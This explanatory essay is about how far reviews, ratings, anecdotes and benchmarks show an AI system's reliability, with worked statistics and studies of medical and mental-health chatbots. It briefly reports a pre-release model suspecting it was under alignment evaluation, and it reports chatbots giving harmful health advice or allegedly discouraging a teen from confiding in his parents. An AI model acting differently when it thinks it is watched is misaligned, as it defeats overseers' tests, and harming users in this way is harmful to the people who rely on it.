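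Audiences often can't tell that a recommendation is paid for. In 2024 the European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only one in five consistently disclosed that it was advertising. Reporting in 2026 also found hidden payments in politics (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*) and music (Michigan Public, *Music influencers are getting paid to promote songs*). Neither article is about AI, but there is little reason to expect AI products to be an exception.

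Labels don't solve the problem if people miss them. In a 2016 experiment by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, fewer than 8% of 242 people recognised that a labelled advertisement in the style of a news article was advertising. Influencers' posts look different, so the share could well be higher for them.

In a 2021 survey by the research company Nielsen, 88% of respondents trusted recommendations from people they knew, more than any other source. Fans of a particular creator can be an exception. MediaPost's *Study Finds Fans Trust Creators As Much Or More Than Friends* (2026) reports that fans of creators who post in episodes trust brand recommendations from their favourites at least as much as those from friends. The result doesn't extend to influencers in general, but these fans are the people an advertiser most wants to reach.

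### What the law forbids

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews and testimonials has barred companies from buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. Companies also may not pay for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, present their own site as an independent source of reviews, or buy fake followers to look popular. Those who knowingly break the rule risk fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Separate FTC guidelines say that paid creators must clearly disclose the payment.

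In January 2025 the FTC alleged that accessiBe had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with accessibility standards, and had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million. The FTC also took action against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce detailed reviews from very little input, but set aside that order in December 2025. Both cases relied on the FTC's older, general powers against deception. In December 2025 the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies under the new rule.

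Britain has banned fake reviews and reviews that conceal a payment since April 2025. Its competition authority can fine companies that break the ban up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. European Union law has banned fake consumer reviews since 2022. It also requires sellers who present reviews as coming from customers to take reasonable steps to check that the reviews are from customers.

All these rules are about whether a review is genuine, so a real customer who has never noticed a chatbot's mistakes can legally give it five stars.

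### Five things to find out about a rating

Suppose the paralegal is choosing a chatbot to find court decisions. One has the top score on Arena, 4.8 stars in an app store, and a glowing video by a creator she follows.

1. **Who voted?** Arena's voters are whoever visits, and the app's raters are whoever bothered. Neither group is likely to include many paralegals.
2. **On what tasks?** Arena's overall score combines requests of every kind, but since November 2025 it has also published rankings by occupation, including one for legal and government work. She should start there.
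3. **Could the voters check the answer?** Few people look up a citation before voting, so even the legal ranking may reward a convincing invention. It can give her a shortlist, but she still has to look up the decisions herself.
4. **Who paid?** She should look for a sponsorship label, a discount code or a link that earns the creator a commission. If she finds one, she can watch the video to learn what the product does and ignore the praise.
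5. **How many versions were tried, and which one is on sale?** She can't learn the number, but she can see whether the score is still preliminary. Many entries on Arena also have a suffix such as "high" or "max", which usually means the model was set to spend more effort on each answer. The free app may use a lower setting.

If two models on her shortlist are within about 20 points of each other, she can treat them as tied and choose by price or by which one gets more of her own past cases right.

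## Comparing what people say with systematic tests

A paralegal who tests two chatbots on thirty of her own past cases and counts the mistakes has done a small systematic evaluation. She chose the cases before seeing any answers and counted every answer, so she can estimate how much luck might have affected her result, which isn't possible with a collection of anecdotes.

Suppose someone tests two chatbots on tasks from her work, and one makes 2 mistakes while the other makes 9. Two equally reliable chatbots would produce a gap that wide only about 4% of the time, so she can reasonably conclude that the first is better at her work. If they made 2 and 5 mistakes, she couldn't conclude this, because equally reliable chatbots would differ by that much over 40% of the time.

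### Successes without a denominator

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several well-known open problems in mathematics. In a lecture that year, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator. They add that outsiders often don't know how much a solution cost or how much mathematicians helped.

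Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Bloom runs the website of Erdős problems. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 problems still open there, for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems worked on all 68 without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to write each proof or disproof in a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none.

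That looks very low next to the 372 results that OpenAI published in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That is about 234 full solutions from roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 45%. These figures can all be right because the problems, models and budgets differed.

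### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a friend reports that a program has been right 20 times out of 20. If the program fails a fraction p of the time, the chance of n right answers in a row is

(1 − p)^n

An AI system that fails 14% of the time will still give 20 right answers in a row about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so 20 right answers rule out only failure rates above 14%. Dividing three by the number of answers gives nearly the same limit.

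| Right answers in a row | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a test does turn up failures, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

where f is the share of cases that failed and n is the number of cases. Twenty failures in 1,000 cases give a failure rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The formula breaks down when failures are very few. For 2 failures in 100 cases it gives a range that starts below zero, while an exact calculation gives 0.2% to 7%.

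Margins like these make many comparisons inconclusive. If one program fails 20 times in 1,000 and its rival fails 30 times, the first appears to fail a third less often, but two equally reliable programs would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. The Erdős test is good evidence that all five systems fail on most problems of that kind, but it provides very little evidence that Astra is ahead of the others. If two equally good systems had two successes between them, one system would have both half the time.

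Researchers often report test results without a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests, although Chatbot Arena had popularised them for its scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

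### Common errors and rare ones

Personal use is a good way to find common faults, but not rare ones. If a program fails one time in five, a user who can recognise a failure has a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one in fourteen tries. The table gives the chance that a user sees at least one error.

| The program errs once in | 20 uses, user spots every error | 200 uses, user spots every error | 200 uses, user spots one error in five |
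|---|---|---|---|
| 5 answers | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 20 answers | 64% | Almost 100% | 87% |
| 100 answers | 18% | 87% | 33% |
| 1,000 answers | 2% | 18% | 4% |

If an AI system has a fault that causes one wrong answer in every 1,000, and people each ask it 200 questions and notice one error in five, about 96 out of 100 of them will never notice the fault. A company that uses the system to answer 50,000 such questions a year will still get about 50 wrong answers.

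Rare faults matter more when an error would do more harm. Someone who uses a program to suggest names for a cat can ignore a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers, but someone who uses it to transfer money can't. Personal experience won't show the person transferring money whether the program is reliable enough, however long they have used it.

### What a good score can hide

A test's margin of error covers only chance in which cases were picked, not the error from using the wrong kind of case.

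A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. Bean and 28 other experts looked for construct validity in tests from articles presented at leading AI conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the people in an invented conversation believe. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to.

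The review's best example is an exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers. The review's percentages are approximate. When second reviewers read 46 of the articles, their agreement with the first was only 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement. The review doesn't cover tests published since 2024.

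A fixed test, even a realistic one, doesn't measure how well a model answers the questions people choose to ask it. People can also get poor results from a model that does well on its own, as happened in a trial of medical chatbots.

Some models may have been trained on the test questions. In the review, 38% of the tests reused material from earlier tests or human examinations, which makes this more likely. Suppose a model was trained on 300 of a test's 1,000 questions, and it gets all of those right and 70% of the rest. It will score 79% on the test but answer only 70% of a user's new questions correctly.

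Keeping questions private partly protects a test from models training on them. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, is mostly private, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. That access is a good reason to look for a second test before comparing OpenAI's models with anyone else's, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

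Tests also contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, and removed 7. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a flawless model would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

Companies choose which of their scores to announce. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs the test recorded that score with a special adapter for the provider, and 62.7% with its standard setup. Both results are genuine, and OpenAI highlighted the higher one. It reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work that OpenAI created.

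Finally, a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion is a bigger problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model hides its mistakes, than for tests of arithmetic.

These are good reasons to read a test critically, but most of them don't justify relying on word of mouth instead. Anyone can look up who paid for a test, what the questions were like and which setup produced the score. A friend's praise comes with no such record and can have many of the same faults.

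### How quickly scores and reputations go stale

Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025 because models were getting too good at the easier tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, often by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into a question a computer could mark. The best model scored about 5%. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

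Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 remaining problems private, and 40 right out of 41 is 97.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%, which would be three problems fewer. A gap that small could easily be due to luck, but the rise from 5% is too large for that.

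The age of the evidence matters as much for a systematic test as for an anecdote. Someone who judged AI's mathematical ability by the July 2025 score was right to rely on a systematic test, but was badly wrong by the following autumn. If a program's failure rate halves every six months, one that failed 8% of the time in a careful test eighteen months ago now fails 1% of the time. A friend who tried it last week and got ten correct answers may be a better guide than that test.

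Many people don't use the newest AI models. Only about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in April 2026 that people had split into two groups. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from silly mistakes, while the other used the latest models for professional work and had watched them improve enormously. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would guess, and that it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when asked. The two groups could therefore both describe ChatGPT accurately while talking about systems two years apart.

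Polling is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American adults, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to think AI was better than humans at each of three types of reasoning. They may have come to think this by using newer models, or they may have started using AI because they already thought so.

Old impressions of an AI system can be too low or too high. Early experience of a system's weaknesses leads people to underestimate it later, according to research summarised in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026). But *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept their trust even when an update had made the system worse. Some people assume that the latest version must be better. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports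 that when people work with an AI system, their joint performance drops after an update because their picture of where the system fails is out of date, then recovers as they learn the new pattern. A user who never hears about the update may not know there is a new pattern to learn.

Online opinion reacts quickly to new versions of AI models, but often to something other than accuracy. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,000 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts about a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative, and compared equal periods before and after each release.

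| Release | Change in share of positive posts | Change in share of negative posts | What many of the posts were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | −10.5 points | A coding tool that became widely available |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points | The loss of the older GPT-4o, and a sense that quality had dropped |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 points | +16.0 points | Errors and downtime as new users rushed in |

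Some of the GPT-5 complaints were about reliability, with users reporting that it had broken their writing and coding routines. Others were about losing a familiar companion. Some of the DeepSeek complaints were about being unable to reach the service, which is poor evidence about the quality of its answers. After GPT-4o launched, the share of posts about disappointed expectations rose by 19.4 points, largely because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users couldn't yet use.

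The long-term trend is an even poorer measure of reliability. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025, while its models improved greatly on almost every test. Expectations probably rose too. Reddit users are keener on technology than most people, so the wider public may well react more slowly.

### The case for trying it yourself

Many experienced users judge a new model by trying it on their own tasks and seeing how it feels, rather than by relying on published tests. This practice is known as "vibe-testing". Its defenders argue that they can't tell from a score whether a model explains things clearly or fits the way they work.

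Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about how they judge AI models. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model, meaning they had judged it by trying it informally, and 86% had found that a model felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. Their criteria included correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their work (41%). The respondents were volunteers from social media, and nearly all used AI daily, so the percentages don't apply to the public.

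The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons of models, from sources such as YouTube reviews, blogs and Reddit threads. They found that reviewers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. Two reviewers can therefore give the same request to the same two models, get correct answers from both, and recommend different ones. A review is most useful to people who do similar work to the reviewer and want similar things.

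Itzhak and colleagues then tried to make the practice systematic. They took 200 programming problems from existing tests and wrote profiles of four kinds of user, from beginner to advanced. A language model rewrote each problem as each kind of user might phrase it, and other language models compared the answers from that user's point of view. When the judges took the beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the personalised ones. It won 8% when the problems were reworded without being personalised.

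This strongly supports the claim that the best model depends on who is asking, but it is weaker evidence for vibe-testing as people practise it, because no human judged the answers. GPT-5.1 also helped judge comparisons that included its own answers. Informal testers, moreover, have no fixed list of problems and may stop at the first impressive answer.

The paralegal can easily run a systematic test herself. She can write down her thirty cases before she starts, put each one to the chatbot in a new conversation, check the answers against decisions she has already looked up, and note the date and the version. The cases match her work, and nobody has published them as a test. If she finds no mistakes, the failure rate on her work is probably below 10%. She would need a larger test, run by somebody with more time, to find a fault that occurs once in 200 cases.

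### One product, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a company sells a program that writes the minutes of meetings from recordings. Five colleagues have each used it 20 times and seen no mistakes. If they notice only one in five of its mistakes, their 100 uses with no noticed mistakes rule out only error rates above about 15%. A post with 3 million views shows that the program recorded a board as approving a plan the board had rejected. The program has 4.7 stars from 12,000 ratings. A university tested the version sold in March on 1,000 recordings chosen beforehand, and the program got a decision wrong in 20 of them.

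| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Five colleagues' praise | The program is convenient and doesn't make frequent, obvious mistakes in that office's meetings | Any error rate up to about 15%, and how it copes with other accents or noisier rooms |
| The viral failure, if genuine | The program can reverse a decision, so someone should check the decisions in every set of minutes | How often this happens, and whether the company has fixed it |
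| 4.7 stars | Most people who bothered to rate it like it | Whether they compared the minutes with the recording, and whether anyone paid for the ratings |
| The university's test | The March version got a decision wrong in about 2% of recordings like those in the test, plus or minus 0.9 points | How today's version does, and how far the reader's meetings resemble the recordings |

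## Deciding about AI in health and mental health

A mistake about chest pain can kill someone, but many people still ask chatbots about their health. According to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In March, KFF (2026) found that 16% had used it for mental health in the past year.

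### Who sends people to a chatbot

Polls provide more information about why people use AI for health than about who suggested it. Pew offered eight reasons, including speed, cost and privacy, but a recommendation was not among them. In a Gallup survey covered in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), about seven in ten recent users said they wanted quick answers, wanted more information or were curious. Friends and family may still influence the choice. For example, someone who wants a quick answer may open ChatGPT because a sister recommended it.

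KFF found that 36% of people who look for health advice on social media gave learning from people with the same condition or similar experiences as a major reason for doing so. Fellow patients are good judges of what an illness is like and whether a chatbot explained it clearly, but they are much worse at judging whether it was right about a drug interaction, unless something went wrong and they traced the cause.

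People are also confident in their ability to judge what they hear. In the same poll, which did not test that ability, 80% thought they could tell true from false health information when it came from a doctor, 77% when it came from family and friends, and 56% when it came from AI. The figure for AI was 69% among monthly users and 51% among everyone else.

Pew Research Center found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful and 48% call it somewhat helpful. An answer can help by being correct, clear or calming, so these ratings don't measure accuracy alone. Most rashes clear up on their own, for example, so a person whose rash is gone in a week may find almost any reassuring answer helpful.

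Some people who ask a chatbot about their health would otherwise get no advice. Among those who used AI for health, 19% told KFF that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was not having a regular one. A chatbot less reliable than a doctor could still leave these people better off, so telling them never to use one can also do harm.

### Approval from doctors and regulators

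In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, 2025), several of the 21 people interviewed said that a doctor's endorsement or guidance from a health regulator would make them trust an AI health app more and be more willing to use it. One said that if a therapist recommended an app and it helped, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected". So an endorsement can stop people from checking things the endorser never looked at. The participants were aged 20 to 36 and were interviewed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

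How well an endorsement indicates reliability depends on what the endorser checked. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device for a stated use, based on evidence about that use. A doctor who recommends an app may have read a trial of it or only heard from patients who like it. It helps to ask the doctor what they have seen the app get wrong, because someone who has checked it will usually have an answer.

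Public institutions also lend credibility, although people don't always act on it. Alzghaibi and Alfuraydan (2026), in *AI chatbots for health information-seeking and self-diagnosis among Saudi university students*, surveyed 511 students in 2024. About 65% agreed that universities or health institutions should provide verified chatbots. Yet 355 students had used ChatGPT for health information and 154 had used the health ministry's chatbot. When students chose what made them trust a chatbot's advice, 397 picked accuracy and 231 picked endorsement by health authorities. Students can seldom check a chatbot's accuracy themselves, so an endorsement may be the closest substitute.

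In a second Saudi survey, *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*, Alzghaibi, Mughal and colleagues (2026) questioned 322 people with high blood pressure. They conclude that familiarity with the ministry's digital services builds trust in medical chatbots, but their analysis found no significant direct link between the two. The indirect link they report runs through a factor that lowered trust. The survey is therefore poor support for the idea that trust in a ministry carries over to its chatbot.

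Others' opinions seem to matter most to older people when they are new to health chatbots. In *Understanding older adults' acceptance of Chatbots in healthcare delivery*, Yu and Chen (2024) surveyed 428 Chinese people aged 60 or over who had used one. Encouragement from other people and the media predicted their intention to use chatbots about as strongly as perceived usefulness did (0.286 and 0.294 on a standardised scale). Among those with more than half a year's experience, encouragement was not a significant predictor. Similarly, in Microsoft's logs, colleagues' use predicted first use better than continued use. Many people are now new users. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that first-time users and adults aged 45 and over account for the biggest increases.

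All these studies asked people only once what they thought, wanted or intended. Like Microsoft's logs, they can't show cause, since people who already like chatbots may notice other people's approval of them more. Intentions also predict behaviour only loosely. In *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma* (Moradbakhti, Peters and colleagues, 2026), 53% of 1,257 British people with asthma were interested in using a chatbot for it. The most interested were those who thought their asthma more serious and felt less confident managing it, and the quality of the advice would affect them most.

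### Advice that sounds right

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg used an experiment to avoid the difficulty of establishing cause. In July 2025 they randomly told 1,502 American adults that written health advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The wording was the same for all three. In one scenario, a person trying to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs. In another, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room.

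All the advice was medically accurate. Half of the participants got advice that matched common expectations, such as seeking emergency care at once, and the other half got advice that contradicted those expectations, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

| What varied | Credibility of the advice, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 |
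| "AI nurse" | 3.13 |
| Advice that matched expectations | 3.46 |
| Advice that went against expectations | 3.12 |

Whether the advice sounded right mattered about as much as whether a person or a machine gave it. It mattered more in the chest-pain scenario, where the gap between expected and unexpected advice was 0.48 points, than in the scenario about eggs, where it was 0.20. A system labeled an "AI nurse" scored no better than ChatGPT.

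The gap between human and machine was much smaller than people's general opinions suggest. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery* (Aras, Drakos and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 568 Americans, in which 92.3% said they would trust a physician to diagnose a serious illness and 14.6% said they would trust ChatGPT. The two surveys differ in date, sample and wording, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, people may well reject the idea of a diagnosis by ChatGPT and then accept a sensible-looking paragraph from it.

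Judging advice by whether it sounds right fails when a person's expectations are wrong, which is when they most need advice. It also affects what they tell others, since someone who reports that a chatbot "gave me great advice" may mean that it agreed with them. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Landrum cautioned that the experiment tested how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell when AI advice is wrong. The cases were also hypothetical, and frightened people may respond differently.

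### A diagnosis and a poisoning

In September 2023 the American television programme Today reported on a boy called Alex, who had been in pain for three years and seen 17 doctors. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. She took the idea to a neurosurgeon, who looked at the scan and confirmed the diagnosis. The story spread widely.

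In August 2025 three doctors in Seattle published a case report about a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, which he bought online, in place of table salt. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began hallucinating. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

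Alex's story shows that a chatbot can suggest a rare diagnosis that many doctors have missed, but we can't tell from it how many other parents typed in scan notes and got a frightening suggestion that turned out to be wrong. The man's story shows that someone can poison himself after asking a chatbot about his diet. The doctors never saw his conversation, so his story doesn't establish what the chatbot told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. He may have read a suggestion about cleaning products as one about food.

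Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, according to an OpenAI statement that Landrum and colleagues quote, so both stories would exist whether chatbots were good or bad on average. The case report is still useful to doctors, who learn from such reports about harms they hadn't thought of. A doctor who has read it may now ask a confused patient about bromide.

The most useful difference between the stories is whether someone else could check the chatbot's answer before the person acted on it. The mother took a suggestion to someone who could check it against a scan, so a wrong one would have wasted an appointment. The man acted on his own for three months. A chatbot's reliability was equally unknown in both cases, but the mother depended on it much less.

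### Chatbots alone and in people's hands

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of AI tests described in the previous section, ran a randomised trial with colleagues to find out whether chatbots help ordinary people make medical decisions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man getting a terrible headache on a night out, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The 1,298 British participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

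When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Judging from the conversations, this was partly because many participants left out important symptoms, as patients do. A doctor would have asked about them. Chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but participants didn't always pick it. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

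The trial is strong evidence against judging a medical chatbot by its exam results, even when a company reports them truthfully. It is weaker evidence about the chatbots people use today, because it tested models from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable and may ask better questions. The participants were also acting a part, and a person with a real headache can answer questions that no script covers. Only another trial with members of the public can show whether the gap has closed, since the older models also had excellent exam scores.

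A test of a newer product found errors even when no real users were involved. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of emergencies it advised less urgent care than doctors thought necessary. In borderline cases, it was far more likely to change its advice, usually towards less urgent care, when the case mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. A user who repeats a friend's false reassurance to a chatbot can therefore receive medical advice that reflects it. The researchers chose hard cases and allowed no follow-up questions, so 52% is not the error rate an ordinary user should expect.

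Trained users seem to benefit more from such systems. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied about 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant that flagged possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. Patients in the two groups reported feeling better at similar rates. OpenAI had a stake in the result, but the result fits the British trial, because clinicians know which details to record and can recognise a bad suggestion.

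A patient's glowing report about a medical chatbot thus partly reflects how well the patient uses it. A retired nurse who describes her symptoms precisely and ignores silly suggestions will get better results than her neighbour, but she won't mention this difference when she recommends the chatbot. The neighbour can narrow the gap by listing every symptom and when it began, asking what other information would help, and calling a doctor or an ambulance if the symptoms are alarming, regardless of the chatbot's answer.

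### Relief and worsening

People who use chatbots for emotional support often describe them warmly. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. Pew Research Center, however, found that Americans are more likely to think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Many of the sceptics have presumably heard about the worst cases in the news, while the students had kept using Replika.

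Someone who feels better after talking to a chatbot can easily credit it and tell others. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. A 2013 analysis by Harvey Whiteford and colleagues estimated that 23% of people with untreated depression recover within three months and 53% within a year.

People who get worse are much harder to hear from. They may blame their illness, stop using the chatbot without telling anyone, or be too ashamed or exhausted to post about it. If a chatbot has encouraged someone's delusions, they may think it is the only one who understands them. If a person dies, only their family can tell the story, and only if they find the conversations.

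Suppose 1,000 depressed people use a chatbot that has no effect. After three months, 230 have recovered and 100 are worse. If one in five of those who recovered recommend it and one in fifty of those who got worse complain, newcomers will hear 46 recommendations and 2 complaints. If the chatbot instead doubled the number who got worse, newcomers would hear 46 recommendations and 4 complaints, so its reputation would be nearly as good.

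Randomised trials avoid this problem by counting every participant, including people who would never post about their experience. The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 106 adults to four weeks of access and 104 to a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31% in those with anxiety. Both reductions were significantly larger than those on the waiting list.

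The Therabot trial is good evidence that a therapy chatbot can help, but it doesn't show that every chatbot people confide in will. Because the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting attention and expecting to improve. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. People who confide in a general chatbot don't each have staff monitoring their conversations this way.

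Trials can miss harm too. Ulf Jonsson and colleagues (2014) looked at 132 trials of psychological treatments and found any sign of harm monitoring in only 21%. A reader of a chatbot trial should look for how many people got worse as well as the average improvement.

A randomised trial of 700 women at risk found that Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, modestly reduced their concerns about weight and shape. The version tested gave answers its designers had written. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, was offering Tessa to the public when an activist, Sharon Maxwell, posted that it had advised her to count calories and lose weight. An official at the charity publicly disputed her account until Maxwell supplied screenshots. The charity then took Tessa offline. The company running the chatbot had added generative AI, so Maxwell's documented account was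 better evidence about the current version than the trial was.

Deaths are the hardest cases to weigh. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. That October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With so many people in distress, some would die whatever a chatbot told them, so a count of deaths among users can't show that it caused any. But the transcripts of a single case can show a system responding dangerously, which is reason enough to demand a fix. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services, since a chatbot may miss the danger and can't come in person.

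### Trust granted in stages

Utah is trying a supervised pilot to judge a medical AI, rather than relying on testimonials or exam scores. Becker's Hospital Review (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that on 5 October the state began letting an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and physicians check its decisions less closely as the number of patients grows.

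| Patients | What physicians do | Highest error rate still possible if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Check a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

The right-hand column comes from dividing three by the number of clean cases. The order makes sense because physicians stop errors before they reach anyone while the error rate is least certain, then move to reviewing afterwards once a common fault would probably have appeared. The weekly checks can catch a change in the software or in the kind of patient who applies, though a small sample could miss a rare fault for weeks.

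Headlines about the pilot will probably leave out its limits. Physicians who review a decision can tell whether they would have made it, but not whether the patient's skin improved or whether the patient described it accurately. A harm that affects one patient in 5,000 is unlikely to appear among the first 500. A clean record would also be evidence only about acne and this list of treatments, not about the nearly 200 common medicines that Utah already lets another company's AI renew.

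People can use the same approach at home. Someone with a long-term condition could show a doctor or pharmacist the chatbot's first ten answers before acting on any of them, then check a few each month, and go back to checking every answer after a mistake or a new version. Ten correct answers rule out only error rates above about 26%, so occasional checks are enough for questions about low-salt recipes, but the patient should keep checking every answer about doses.

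## Deciding about AI in driving and legal work

The physicians who check Utah's prescribing AI should catch a common fault within a few hundred patients. Judging the safety of a self-driving car takes longer, because deadly crashes are rare even among human drivers. But police, insurers and regulators count crashes, so people can look up how a driverless taxi compares with a human driver. Nobody keeps a similar count of wrong legal answers, and many people who get a wrong answer never find out.

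### 275 million miles

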